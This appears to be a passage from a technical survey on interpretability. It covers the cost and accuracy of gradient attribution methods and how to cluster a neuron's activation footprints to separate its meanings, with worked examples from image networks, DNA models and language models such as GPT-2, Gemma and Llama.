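Running only the layers between the drivers and the neuron saves the most computation. With Input×Gradient, the backward pass can stop at the layer the footprint covers. Integrated Gradients saves more if its path goes through the hidden activations, because each step can start from those activations and skip every layer below them. If the neuron is in the tenth block of a transformer and the footprint covers the output of the eighth, each step runs two blocks instead of ten. If the path goes through the network's inputs, every step has to start from the first layer.

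Neurons can also share a forward pass when the same image is among their strongest examples. With Integrated Gradients, they can share the pass at each point on the path if they use the same baseline. If the 204,800 instances came from 50,000 different images, 50 steps would take 2.5 million forward passes instead of 10.24 million. The number of backward passes stays the same, because each neuron needs its own gradient.

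A single batch can include different images and different neurons. The analyst picks one activation for each image, adds these activations together and runs the backward pass from the sum. In a network that processes each image independently, every image receives the gradient of its own activation. If two activations are on the same image, the batch needs two copies of that image, or their footprints will blend.

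Batching the path points lets the GPU process many at once, though it doesn't reduce the number of passes. This works for Integrated Gradients because all the points on a straight line are known in advance. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that a variant called guided Integrated Gradients, which chooses each point only after evaluating the one before, took about 20 times as long per step as Integrated Gradients.

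### Memory

Batching increases memory use. Captum's Integrated Gradients puts every path point of every example into one batch by default, so 32 images at 50 steps become a batch of 1,600. At 224 by 224 pixels, those images take up about a gigabyte. The backward pass also uses the stored values of every layer it crosses, which usually take up much more.

A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient memory Issue* ran out of memory this way on a 16-gigabyte GPU. The suggested fix was Captum's `internal_batch_size` setting, which splits the batch into chunks that run one after another. The scores stay the same apart from rounding. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the chunk size can't be smaller than the number of examples, so an analyst who still runs out of memory has to submit fewer images at a time. By default, Alibi limits the batch to 100 and Xplique limits it to 32.

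GradientSHAP's memory use grows with the number of samples in the same way, and it also has to store the baselines. Input×Gradient needs only one copy of each example.

### Signs of too few steps

The first thing to check with Integrated Gradients is the completeness error, or gap. Analysts often express it as a percentage of the change in activation from baseline to input. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) points out that this percentage becomes unstable when the change is close to zero, as it would be for a neuron that fires almost as strongly on the baseline as on the input. The paper instead uses a pooled percentage, which divides the total absolute gap by the total absolute change.

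A pooled figure is useful for choosing m, but it can hide a few bad footprints among many good ones. For grouping, a list of the instances with the largest absolute gaps is also useful, since these are the most likely to end up in the wrong group.

A small gap doesn't guarantee accurate scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness error equals the numerical error in the sum of all the scores. Errors in individual scores can therefore cancel. Take the function s from earlier, which rises with slope 1 and is flat from 1 onwards, and an invented neuron

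a = s(x₁) − s(x₂) + x₃

at the input (6, 6, 1), with a baseline of zero. The activation is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

| Steps | Footprint | Sum | Completeness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | (0.6, −0.6, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | (0.96, −0.96, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| exact | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

With five steps, every sampled point on the path lies where s is already flat, so the footprint omits two of the three drivers but still passes the completeness check.

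Doubling the number of steps exposes the problem because the footprint changes. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting weather and climate models, reports both the completeness gap and the correlation between the scores at m and 2m steps. It finds that completeness still varies a lot at four steps. With evenly spaced points, the longer run contains all the points of the shorter one, so doubling from 50 steps to 100 takes only 50 new gradients.

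Some instances need more steps than others. *XU-RS* used 512 points for 123 of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. That is 73,216 gradients, or 27.9% of what using 2,048 points for every reference would have required. The real saving was smaller because earlier runs and checks also took computing time, and nobody ran all the references at 2,048 points to see whether using fewer reduced accuracy. Still, a sensible routine is to start with 50 steps and keep doubling only for the instances that fail a check.

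### Signs of too few samples

For GradientSHAP, the equivalent check is the spread between repeated runs. In the earlier example with two baselines, where the expected score of x₁ is 0.5, the typical error is 0.39 with 5 samples, 0.19 with 20 and 0.10 with 80. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so it usually takes less compute to find out how much noise would change the grouping than to try to remove all of it. Repeated runs can also be averaged, so two runs of 20 samples give a footprint based on 40.

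Using the same random draws for every instance also helps. One layer back, the slopes are constant, so with shared draws the sampling error shifts all of a neuron's footprints by the same vector and the distances between them stay exact. Over several layers, the error only partly cancels from those distances.

### Choosing a method

The following procedure avoids paying for Integrated Gradients where it makes no difference.

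1. If the footprint covers the layer directly below and the neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum of that layer, use the exact product. It needs no sampling even with dataset baselines, because only each unit's average matters.
2. Otherwise, compute Input×Gradient for every instance.
3. Choose some neurons at random from each layer under study and recompute all their instances with Integrated Gradients. Whole neurons are better than scattered instances, because the aim is to compare groupings.
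4. Cluster both sets of footprints with the same algorithm and settings.
5. If the groups match, keep Input×Gradient. If they don't, use Integrated Gradients for the whole layer.

With 100 sampled neurons, the budget above comes to 204,800 + 500,000 = 704,800 backward passes, about 7% of what Integrated Gradients would need for the full layer.

One way to compare two groupings is the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often they agree on whether a pair of instances belongs together, corrected for chance agreement. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Many clustering algorithms give slightly different groups on each run, so the score between two methods should be compared with the score between two runs on the same footprints. Cosines between the two methods' footprints are a poor substitute for the index, because a shift shared by every footprint can change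 the cosines without changing the groups.

A difference between the groupings doesn't by itself show that Integrated Gradients is right. Setting a few top-scoring drivers to zero gives more direct evidence. In a transformer, this test is worth running even when the groupings agree, because normalization can distort both methods in the same way. AttnLRP is a fast alternative for transformers, taking 0.10 seconds per image in the ViT-B/16 comparison.

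GradientSHAP is worth its sampling noise when no single baseline can represent "nothing present", such as when the neuron fires on a black image or the groups change after switching from a black baseline to a blurred one.

If two or three baselines are enough, running Integrated Gradients from each and averaging the results is simpler. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that does this with a black and a white image. At 50 steps, two baselines require 100 gradients per footprint and add no random error. Using a hundred dataset images as baselines would require 5,000, so GradientSHAP with one or two hundred samples is more practical in that case.

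## Clustering the footprints of one neuron in an image model

Once each activation instance has a footprint, PURE, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, groups the footprints with k-means, a simple clustering algorithm. PURE builds on the earlier ideas of clustering heatmaps and clustering a whole layer's activations.

### Two forerunners

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters explanations of a model's decisions, not of one neuron's activations. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues computed LRP heatmaps for the pictures of a class, shrank them to a common size and applied spectral clustering, which finds sets of similar heatmaps with few links between the sets. A large jump in the eigenvalues (the eigengap) suggests how many well-separated groups there are. For one older type of image classifier, the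 horse heatmaps formed four groups. One showed the horse and rider, another showed hurdles and other riding scenery, and two showed a source tag in the corner of the picture. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The tag probably formed two groups because its position differs between portrait and landscape pictures, which is the usual problem with pixel footprints. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that SpRAy also works with other attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients.

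O'Mahony and colleagues clustered the 100 images that activated a neuron most, using the activations of the whole layer. They averaged each channel over the image and measured the straight-line distances between the images' averages. Next, they used hierarchical clustering to choose the number of groups and k-means to assign the images to them. They then removed images far from their group's centre, which left only 52 of the 100 for the neuron that fires for apples and sports scenes. Other neurons in the layer fired for peacocks and vans, or for toilet paper rolls and the faces of one dog breed.

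### How PURE works

PURE treats a polysemantic neuron as a point where several circuits meet, and aims to separate them by the units that feed them. Dreyer and colleagues applied it to the last layer before the classifier in three sizes of the same image network, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. For each neuron, they took the 100 images in the ImageNet test set that activated it most strongly and computed each image's Gradient×Activation footprint over the layer below.

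They then ran k-means on the 100 footprints. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each footprint to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its footprints, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In the main experiments, k is 2. Each final centre stands for a "virtual neuron", a version of the original neuron that has only one of its circuits.

The groups are often easy to name. PURE split one neuron's images into lipsticks and boars, another's into printed letters and orcas, and a third's into badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard. But it also split the images for a white-spot neuron into spots on dark round objects and spots on birds' wings, which an analyst could reasonably call one concept. With k fixed at 2, PURE splits every neuron, so a split alone is not evidence of two meanings.

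To classify a new image, the analyst computes its footprint and assigns it to the nearest centre. Every image has a nearest centre, even one that hardly activates the neuron or shows something new, so the analyst should set a minimum activation and a maximum distance.

Second, the footprints and centres should be scaled to length 1. Otherwise a faint dog may be grouped with the grids just because its footprint is short, as in the earlier example of clear and faint instances. Scaling matters more here because new images vary more than the top 100 in how strongly they activate the neuron.

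### How the groups compare with CLIP

Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP as an independent measure of whether the pictures in a group show the same thing. CLIP is a model that turns pictures into vectors, with similar pictures getting nearby vectors. They cropped each picture to the part that activated the neuron, then compared the average CLIP distance between pictures in the same group with the average distance between pictures in different groups. A good grouping has a low average distance within groups and a high one between them.

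They ran the same test on two other groupings. One came from clustering the layer's activations, as O'Mahony and colleagues do. The other came from clustering DINOv2 vectors of the cropped pictures, which Dreyer and colleagues regard as an ideal visual separation. PURE separated the pictures better than activation clustering and came close to DINOv2. It also beat activation clustering in all three networks when they set k to 3, 4 or 5.

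In a second experiment, Dreyer and colleagues compared pairs of images without clustering them. Among each neuron's 50 strongest images, they checked whether pairs with a small CLIP distance also had similar footprints. Footprint distances correlated with CLIP distances more strongly than activation distances did, so the advantage of footprints is not specific to k-means.

Part of PURE's lead may come from ignoring the background. CLIP compared cropped images, while the activations came from full ones, so anything outside the crop could only hurt activation clustering. Running the crops through the ResNet and clustering those activations would show how much of the lead remains. The result still supports using footprints, since they are meant to ignore irrelevant content, but it doesn't show that they find the right circuits.

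The test with larger values of k is harder to interpret. As k rose, the distance within groups fell, but the distance between groups often fell too. Dreyer and colleagues take this as a sign that most neurons have roughly one meaning. But a neuron with two meanings would behave the same way. Suppose it has 50 pictures of each concept, with a distance of 0.2 between pictures of the same concept and 1 between pictures of different ones. With two groups, the average distance between groups is 1. If k-means splits each concept's pictures in half to make four groups, a third of the pairs in different groups show the same concept, and the average drops to 0.73. The fall still suggests that few neurons have as many as five meanings.

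### Where the groups and CLIP disagree

In some cases the disagreement seems to come from an error in PURE's clustering. In ResNet-50, neurons 614 and 1055 each have many top images from a single class, lacewings for one and buckeyes for the other. The footprints within that class are so similar that they form one tight group, and all the other images go into the second. Activation clustering makes the same error on both neurons. An analyst can recognize it when nearly all the images in one group share a class label and the other group contains a mix of classes.

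In other cases the problem more likely lies with CLIP. Neuron 271, the apparent triangle detector mentioned earlier, has similar footprints for toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP separates the two. Neuron 1032 seems to respond to lines that spread out from a point, and there too CLIP appears to sort the pictures by the animal or object they show.

For such neurons, a better account of what they detect can get a worse CLIP score. The triangle interpretation comes from looking at the pictures, and Dreyer and colleagues don't report testing it directly by showing the neuron plain triangles. They list only a few of these cases, so it isn't clear how often CLIP misjudges a grouping. They suggest using human judges in future work, as O'Mahony and colleagues had done on a small scale.

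### How many neurons are worth splitting

Dreyer and colleagues estimate that a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's last layer before the classifier gain markedly from being split in two, while most gain a little. For this estimate, they ran k-means with two groups directly on the CLIP vectors of each neuron's cropped pictures, instead of using PURE's groups. They then compared the distance between the two groups with the distance within them.

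The figure probably leaves out many polysemantic neurons. It has no stated cut-off, and a split into two groups works poorly for a neuron with three meanings, such as neuron 1177. Dreyer and colleagues also show five randomly chosen neurons, three of which look polysemantic. If only 300 of the 2,048 neurons were polysemantic, a random sample of five would include at least three of them less than 3% of the time. Five neurons are a small sample, but they fit better with O'Mahony and colleagues' impression that most neurons in a late layer are polysemantic to some degree.

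An analyst with limited time could start with the neurons whose footprints separate most clearly and leave the rest unsplit. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes an index for this kind of screening, followed by closer analysis with a method such as PURE.

### Choosing a clustering algorithm

Dreyer and colleagues tried only k-means on their footprints and left other algorithms to future work. An invented neuron shows how much the choice of algorithm can matter. The 100 images that activate it most strongly are 49 dogs in full view, 49 close-ups of dogs' faces and 2 mazes. Each footprint is a vector of length 1 with values for a fur unit, a snout unit and a grid-line unit.

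| Images | Number | Footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs in full view | 49 | (0.89, 0.45, 0) |
| Close-ups of dogs | 49 | (0.45, 0.89, 0) |
| Mazes | 2 | (0, 0, 1) |

The two kinds of dog are 0.63 apart, and both are 1.41 from the mazes. The correct clustering is presumably one group of dogs and one of mazes, but six common settings give five different results.

| Algorithm and setting | Result |
|---|---|
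| k-means, 2 groups | full-view dogs with the mazes; close-ups |
| k-means, 3 groups | full-view dogs; close-ups; mazes |
| Hierarchical, Ward linkage, threshold 3 | full-view dogs with the mazes; close-ups |
| Hierarchical, average linkage, threshold 1 | all dogs; mazes |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.7, at least 5 neighbours | all dogs; mazes left out |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.5, at least 5 neighbours | full-view dogs; close-ups; mazes left out |

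**k-means** minimizes the total squared distance between the footprints and the centres of their groups. If all the dogs share a group, that total is 9.8. Splitting the dogs and adding the mazes to one half lowers it to 3.8. The mazes are far from their centre, but there are only two of them, so they add little to the total. A neuron whose second meaning is rare can therefore look as if it has two closely related meanings.

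*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that SpRAy also struggles when one group is much smaller than another. SpRAy clusters heatmaps and uses a different algorithm, so the problem is not limited to k-means.

The analyst can catch this error by listing the images farthest from their group's centre. Here the mazes are 1.36 from the centre, while the dogs in the same group are 0.06 away. Increasing k also helps, because with three groups the mazes form their own group.

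A popular way to choose k is the silhouette score, which compares each instance's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. In this example, the wrong two-way split scores 0.94 and the right one only 0.78, because the dogs form two tight clumps. The individual scores are more informative, because the average hides the two mazes' scores of just 0.02 in the wrong split. The silhouette score is also undefined for a single group, so checking whether a neuron has only one meaning requires a test against data with no real groups.

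**Hierarchical clustering** starts with every footprint in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. A tree diagram, or dendrogram, shows the distance at each merge, and the analyst chooses a threshold above which merging stops. O'Mahony and colleagues' neuron for apples and sports has two groups at thresholds between about 16 and 28, but three at the threshold they chose, 15. Their neuron for underwater scenes and scuba divers has two groups only between about 14 and 17, and one above that.

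The range of thresholds is worth reporting along with the number of groups, because a wider range means the groups are more clearly separated. Two groups that stay distinct at thresholds from 16 to 28 are much better separated than two that merge at 17. If a small change in the threshold changes the groups, the data don't determine how many there are.

O'Mahony and colleagues use Ward linkage, which at each step merges the two groups whose merger least increases the variation within groups. In common software, the merge distance grows with group size. Two groups of 50 whose centres are 1.41 apart merge at a distance of 10, and two groups of 200 with the same centres merge at 20. A threshold tuned on 100 images is therefore wrong for 400. Ward linkage also merges small groups early, so in the example it makes the same mistake as k-means.

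Average linkage uses the mean distance between members of the two groups, whatever their size, and it separates the mazes. It usually fails by leaving single odd images outside the main groups until late in the merging, which produces many groups of one or two images. O'Mahony and colleagues discard groups with fewer than five images, which removes the odd images but would also remove the two mazes.

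**Density-based clustering** groups points that lie in crowded regions. In DBSCAN, the user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours, and a point counts as crowded if it has at least that many neighbours within the radius. The algorithm joins crowded points that lie within the radius of each other, and leaves out points that aren't within the radius of any crowded point. Often no single radius suits every concept. If footprints are 0.1 apart within one concept and 0.5 apart within another, a radius of 0.2 finds the first concept and discards the second. A radius of 0.6 finds both, but may merge concepts that are close together.

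HDBSCAN, which Bağcı and colleagues use in place of PURE's k-means, considers all radii and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of them. It infers the number of groups and labels ambiguous instances as outliers. The user still sets the minimum group size, and a concept with fewer examples than that ends up among the outliers. An analyst should therefore look at the outliers, because if several of them show the same thing, the minimum is too high.

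Density-based methods can also fail when footprints are long and noisy. Suppose a neuron has 50 instances of each of two concepts, and the cosine similarity is 0.5 within a concept and 0.3 between concepts. The corresponding distances are 1.0 and 1.18, which are hard to separate by density. The difference is much clearer with k-means, because averaging removes much of the noise from the centres. Each instance is 0.70 from its own centre and 0.95 from the other. This small gap in pairwise distances may be why HDBSCAN labels most instances as outliers or puts nearly all of them in one group. Reducing the footprints to their main directions of variation before clustering can help.

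The number of instances also limits the choice of clustering method. Hierarchical clustering usually compares every pair of footprints, which is trivial for 100. For the 400,000 that Bağcı and colleagues use, it requires 80 billion distances, or about 320 gigabytes at four bytes each.

For 100 footprints, a dendrogram is a good start because it shows several possible groupings at once. The analyst can then run k-means with the numbers of groups that the dendrogram supports and examine the images that change groups. *ExMap* (2024) reports that the choice of clustering algorithm made no significant difference to its results, but it clusters heatmaps of a classifier's decisions to balance the training of a new model. Groups can be useful for training without exactly matching a neuron's concepts, so this result is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter for footprints.

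Many papers also plot the groups in two dimensions with UMAP or t-SNE, which place similar footprints near each other. Lapuschkin and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues and Dreyer and colleagues all use these plots only for display, which is sensible because flattening thousands of dimensions can create gaps that don't exist in the original distances.

### When the footprint has to stay at the input

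Sometimes the units in the layer below are no easier to interpret than the neuron, so the analyst needs to describe the groups in terms of the input. This is common in models that take DNA sequences as input. Biologists want to know which motif, a short pattern of the letters A, C, G and T, activates a unit. The same motif can occur anywhere in the sequence, so clustering whole input footprints would group them by the motif's position.

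TF-MoDISco avoids this by extracting short segments with high attribution scores and aligning them before clustering. In the earlier six-pixel strip, the extracted segment is (3, 3) whether the bright pair is on the left or the right.

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) applies a faster version of the tool, TF-MoDISco-lite, to individual units of a network that predicts how accessible stretches of zebrafish DNA are in 12 cell types. For each selected unit and cell type, the analysis takes the 500 sequences in which the unit contributes most to the prediction. TF-MoDISco-lite extracts the segments, clusters them and merges each cluster into a pattern, with separate patterns for positive and negative scores. The analysis then compares the patterns with a database of 1,019 known motifs. Patterns from several first-layer units matched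 motifs of proteins with known roles in the relevant cells.

These heatmaps start from the network's prediction for a cell type and pass through the unit, so they reflect how the network uses the unit as well as what activates it. Starting from the activation itself, which the paper also describes as an option, is better for grouping a neuron's activations.

Because TF-MoDISco clusters segments, it can return two patterns for one concept if a neuron fires only when two different motifs occur together. The analyst can check for this by counting how often segments from both groups come from the same sequence. The alignment step is also harder to use on photographs. A DNA motif has nearly the same length and order of bases each time, but a dog can appear at any size and from any angle, so shifting the segments isn't enough to make them match.

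In *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) compared heatmaps of photographs without aligning them. To find the features that a ResNet-34 uses to recognize bird species, they used a variant of LRP that gives every neuron its own heatmap for each image, about 8,000 in all. For each species, they kept the heatmaps of the 300 most relevant neurons and condensed them into ten per image. They then clustered these heatmaps, treating each one, paired with its image, as a separate item.

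Each item's vector has 300 entries, one for each neuron. Each entry is the cosine similarity between the item's condensed heatmap and that neuron's heatmap of the same image. If a white wing stripe is on the left in one picture and on the right in another, the two condensed heatmaps don't overlap. But in each picture, the condensed heatmap overlaps with the heatmaps of the neurons that detect white stripes, so the two vectors are similar.

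Kondapaneni and colleagues clustered these vectors with DBSCAN, separately for each of five species. One or two groups per species matched features that bird experts use, such as the white wing stripes of the Bohemian waxwing and the yellow belly of the cedar waxwing. Some of the other groups showed sensible features that nobody had annotated, and the rest were harder to interpret.

The groups describe a species, but the same idea should also work for a neuron. An analyst could compare a neuron's heatmap on each image with the heatmaps of units in a lower layer. This gives a vector with one entry per unit, like a previous-layer footprint, but each entry measures whether the unit responds to the same part of the picture as the neuron, not whether it drives the neuron. A unit that detects collars could score high on dog pictures without contributing to the neuron's activation. The method also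 takes a lot of compute, because 300 heatmaps for each of 100 images require 30,000 backward passes per neuron.

A simpler method clusters each heatmap together with its picture. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) does this for whole decisions rather than single neurons, because clustering the heatmaps alone separated the pictures poorly. With four groups, two had only 14 and 4 members. Adding the picture makes the groups look more coherent, but it also brings back everything in the picture that the neuron ignores, so a dog under a blue sky may again be grouped with a fence under a blue sky.

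## Grouping by drivers in language models

A neuron in an MLP layer receives only the vector of the token it fires on, but that vector can hold information from any earlier token. Attention heads in the layers below bring in this information by adding their outputs to the vector. Each MLP layer also adds its output, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

A footprint for text can therefore cover the entries of that vector, the heads and earlier units that wrote to it, or the tokens themselves, and this choice determines what the groups can show.

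### Neuron embeddings

Foote uses the entries of the vector. If h is the vector that enters the MLP layer and w holds the neuron's weights, the neuron embedding has the entries

eᵢ = hᵢ · wᵢ

These entries and the neuron's bias add up to the pre-activation, so a neuron embedding is the same as the exact one-layer footprint. Foote computes it only for the token with the strongest activation in each text. Later tokens can't affect the result, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right.

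Foote clusters the embeddings hierarchically by cosine distance, merging two groups only if they are at most 0.5 apart on average. Processing 10,000 web texts for every neuron in GPT2-small took a few hours on one GPU. One neuron in layer 7 had six groups. Texts with the same key token merged first, followed by texts that expressed the same idea in different words. Two of the groups were about numbers of events and were close together on the tree, so a slightly higher cut-off might have left five. Foote reports that neurons with several related behaviours are common in GPT2-small.

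Foote also proposes the average distance between a neuron's embeddings as a measure of polysemanticity. He trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's activations through a larger set of mostly inactive units, on a small digit classifier. Penalizing units for responding to dissimilar inputs reduced the average distance from 0.21 to 0.08. This shows that the penalty works, but not that the units became easier to interpret, because the penalty targets nearly the same quantity that the measure captures. With the penalty, replacing the classifier's activations with the autoencoder's version lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 without it.

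Neuron embeddings depend on the axes of the residual stream, which are somewhat arbitrary. The footprints of image networks mostly avoid this weakness because a ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the units below an image neuron a less arbitrary set of axes. In a transformer such as Llama, rotating every token's vector and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's outputs exactly the same. The footprints would change, though, as an invented neuron with two inputs shows.

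| | Vector in text 1 | Vector in text 2 | Weights | Footprints | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1) and (0, 1) | 1 |

The pre-activation is 1 in every case and every footprint is exact, but the two texts belong in different groups with one set of axes and in the same group with the other.

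Foote's groups look sensible, so the axes that GPT-2 learned probably have some meaning. An analyst can test how much the groups depend on the axes by applying the same random rotation to the vectors and the weights, then clustering again. An analyst can also use drivers that don't depend on the axes, such as the total contribution of an attention head, which is a single number that rotation doesn't change.

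### How far back the drivers lie

A neuron embedding also doesn't show which words put the information into the vector. *ADAG* measured how far back those words are in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It took 128 random neurons from each layer, found the texts that activated them most strongly among 1,000 web documents, and computed an Input×Gradient footprint over the tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the neurons well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a growing share of the attribution went to tokens further back.

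Many tools display a short snippet around the token where a neuron fires, but this snippet often leaves out what caused the firing. An analyst who reads ten such snippets for a neuron in a middle layer may see no pattern even if the neuron has a single clear meaning.

This result excludes the opening marker, which received most of the attribution in later layers. *ADAG* suggests that heads with nothing useful to copy tend to attend to the marker. The method also uses RelP, which assigns no attribution to a word that only directs attention elsewhere. The result therefore describes where the copied information comes from, and the full set of causes may be spread even more widely.

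### CircuitLens: grouping by earlier features and heads

CircuitLens (Golimblevskaia et al.) groups the activations of transcoder features instead of ordinary neurons, and traces their drivers back through attention. Each feature takes a weighted sum of the token's vector, as a neuron does, so the same kind of footprint applies.

The method computes contributions from two sources. An earlier feature contributes its activation times the match between its output weights and the later feature's input weights. An earlier token contributes through each attention head:

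contribution = attention weight × (what the head copies from the token · the feature's input weights)

For example, if a head attends to a name eight tokens earlier with a weight of 0.6, and the dot product in brackets is 5, the name contributes 0.6 × 5 = 3 through that head.

The grouping works as follows:

1. Sample 100 activations of the feature across its whole range of strengths. The sampling favours strong activations, which are rare, but doesn't take only the strongest.
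2. For each text, list the main contributors. An entry for a head also records how many tokens back the source was.
3. Drop every contributor that appears in too few of the texts.
4. Compare each pair of lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared entries divided by the number of different entries in both lists together.
5. Cluster the texts with a density-based algorithm. The main text names DBSCAN and an appendix names HDBSCAN, with a radius of 0.7.

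If one text has the contributors {A, B, C} and another has {A, B, D}, the lists share two of four distinct contributors, so their similarity is 0.5. Because the lists omit scores, a contributor that supplies half the activation counts as much as one that barely made the list. This makes the comparison less sensitive to noise in the scores, but it discards information that cosine similarity would use.

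Recording the distance solves the alignment problem of token footprints, because "one token back" means the same in every text. But if a head copies a name from eight tokens back in one text and eleven in another, the two entries don't match, and step 3 may remove both. An analyst who expects the distance to vary could list the head without it.

Step 3 can also hide rare meanings. With 100 texts and a cut-off of 5%, it would remove every driver specific to a meaning with four examples, leaving those texts with only the drivers they share with the others.

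### What CircuitLens found

The examples come from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. The activations of one feature in layer 12 had no clear overall pattern. Golimblevskaia and colleagues then masked each text except for the token where the feature fired and the tokens that contributed most through attention. The remaining words showed that the feature fires on references to things already mentioned or marked as definite. Contributing words included "the", "this", "former" and "latter".

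The activations of one feature in layer 21 fell into several groups with different drivers. In one group, the feature fired on ordinary words such as "and", "our" and "the" in texts about anatomy. Its drivers there included earlier features for body parts and joint diseases, and the model then produced names of body parts. A description based only on the words it fired on would have left out the anatomical theme. In another group, the drivers were features for dashes and hyphenated expressions. Medical features and features for abbreviations drove a third group.

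Some earlier features appeared among the drivers in most of the texts and were hard to interpret. Such shared drivers make unrelated texts look more alike, as the always-active brightness unit did in the earlier example. CircuitLens filters out contributors that are too rare but not those that are too common.

Features had 1.05 groups on average in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that their usual setting often splits a single meaning into several groups, so these counts can exceed the number of meanings. For example, one feature fires on colour words, mostly in descriptions of clothing. With a radius of 0.7, the clustering produced one group of white clothes and one of green or black boxes and bags, and treated a grey mouse and a blue frock as outliers. With a radius of 0.8, all the texts formed one group, which they consider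 the clearer interpretation.

They also had a language model describe each group, merged the descriptions into one per feature and scored the results. Clarity measures whether texts written to match the description activate the feature. Responsiveness measures whether the feature fires more strongly on natural texts that match, and purity measures whether it fires only on those. The baseline, MaxAct*, describes a feature from 15 of the 1,000 texts that activate it most strongly, without grouping them. The table gives averages over the ten layers tested.

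| Method | Data | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens | 24 million tokens, all strengths | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| CircuitLens | 2.3 billion tokens, strongest texts | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| MaxAct* | 2.3 billion tokens, strongest texts | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

On the same large dataset, CircuitLens is clearly better than the baseline on clarity, slightly better on responsiveness and about equal on purity. With the small dataset, it does worse than the baseline on all three. The two CircuitLens rows differ in both the amount of data and the sampling, so it's unclear from the table which caused the drop.

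The comparison also can't show how much the grouping itself helped, because CircuitLens masks the texts and uses different prompts as well. An experiment using the same masked texts with and without grouping would isolate its effect.

The analysis took about 8 GPU-hours per 1,000 features, or roughly 0.3 seconds per text, after a one-off run of 5 hours to record the activations. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that gradient-based attribution could extend the method beyond transcoders. With transcoders, the lists stay short because only a few features are active on each token. Most neurons in an MLP layer have some activation on every token, so step 2 would need a stricter cut-off for them.

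### ADAG groups neurons instead of activations

*ADAG* uses similar footprints to group neurons that do the same job on a fixed set of prompts. The methods above instead take a single neuron and group the occasions on which it fired for the same reason. *ADAG*'s groups therefore don't show whether any one neuron has several meanings.

Polysemantic neurons are hard to group with this approach. *ADAG* averages the similarity of two neurons over all the prompts in which both matter, then places each neuron in a single group. If a neuron has one role on half the prompts and another on the rest, the average blends the two.

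For every prompt, each neuron gets an attribution profile with two parts. The input part gives the Input×Gradient attribution of each token in the prompt. The output part gives the neuron's effect on each candidate next token, computed as the neuron's activation times the gradient of that token's logit (the score that the model turns into a probability).

*ADAG* compares two neurons by the cosine of their input parts and the cosine of their output parts. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean, which is high only if both cosines are high. Two neurons with cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 get a similarity of 0.18, whereas an ordinary mean would give 0.5. This keeps apart neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in different directions. Spectral clustering then divides the neurons into groups, and the analyst chooses how many.

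*ADAG* compared this design with simpler ones on a set of questions about state capitals. The results below are for 64 groups.

| Clustering method | Variation in group size | Silhouette score | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalized spectral | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalized spectral | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalized spectral | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
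| Ordinary mean, unnormalized spectral | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| k-means on the joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward linkage on the joined profiles | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |
| Standard spectral on the joined profiles | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

Variation in group size is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. With 64 groups it can't be much above 8, so a value of 7.12 means that one group holds nearly all the neurons. Normalizing has the largest effect on how even the group sizes are. It adjusts for how strongly each neuron resembles the others overall, so that weakly connected neurons don't split off into tiny groups.

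The chosen design does best on balance and on opposite effects but not on silhouette score, and even the best silhouette score is low. Balance matters in *ADAG* because a single huge group is useless for describing a circuit. The same goal doesn't apply to grouping one neuron's activations, where the correct groups can be very unequal in size. For example, a correct grouping of Foote's neuron with a 50-to-1 split would score badly on balance.

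### The state-capitals test

*ADAG* tested the 64 groups by setting all the neurons in a group to zero and checking how the model's answer changed. The main example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model answers with "Austin" with 96.5% probability. For most groups, removal changed little, but for three, the effect matched the group's automatic label well.

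| Group removed | Result |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" rises to 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

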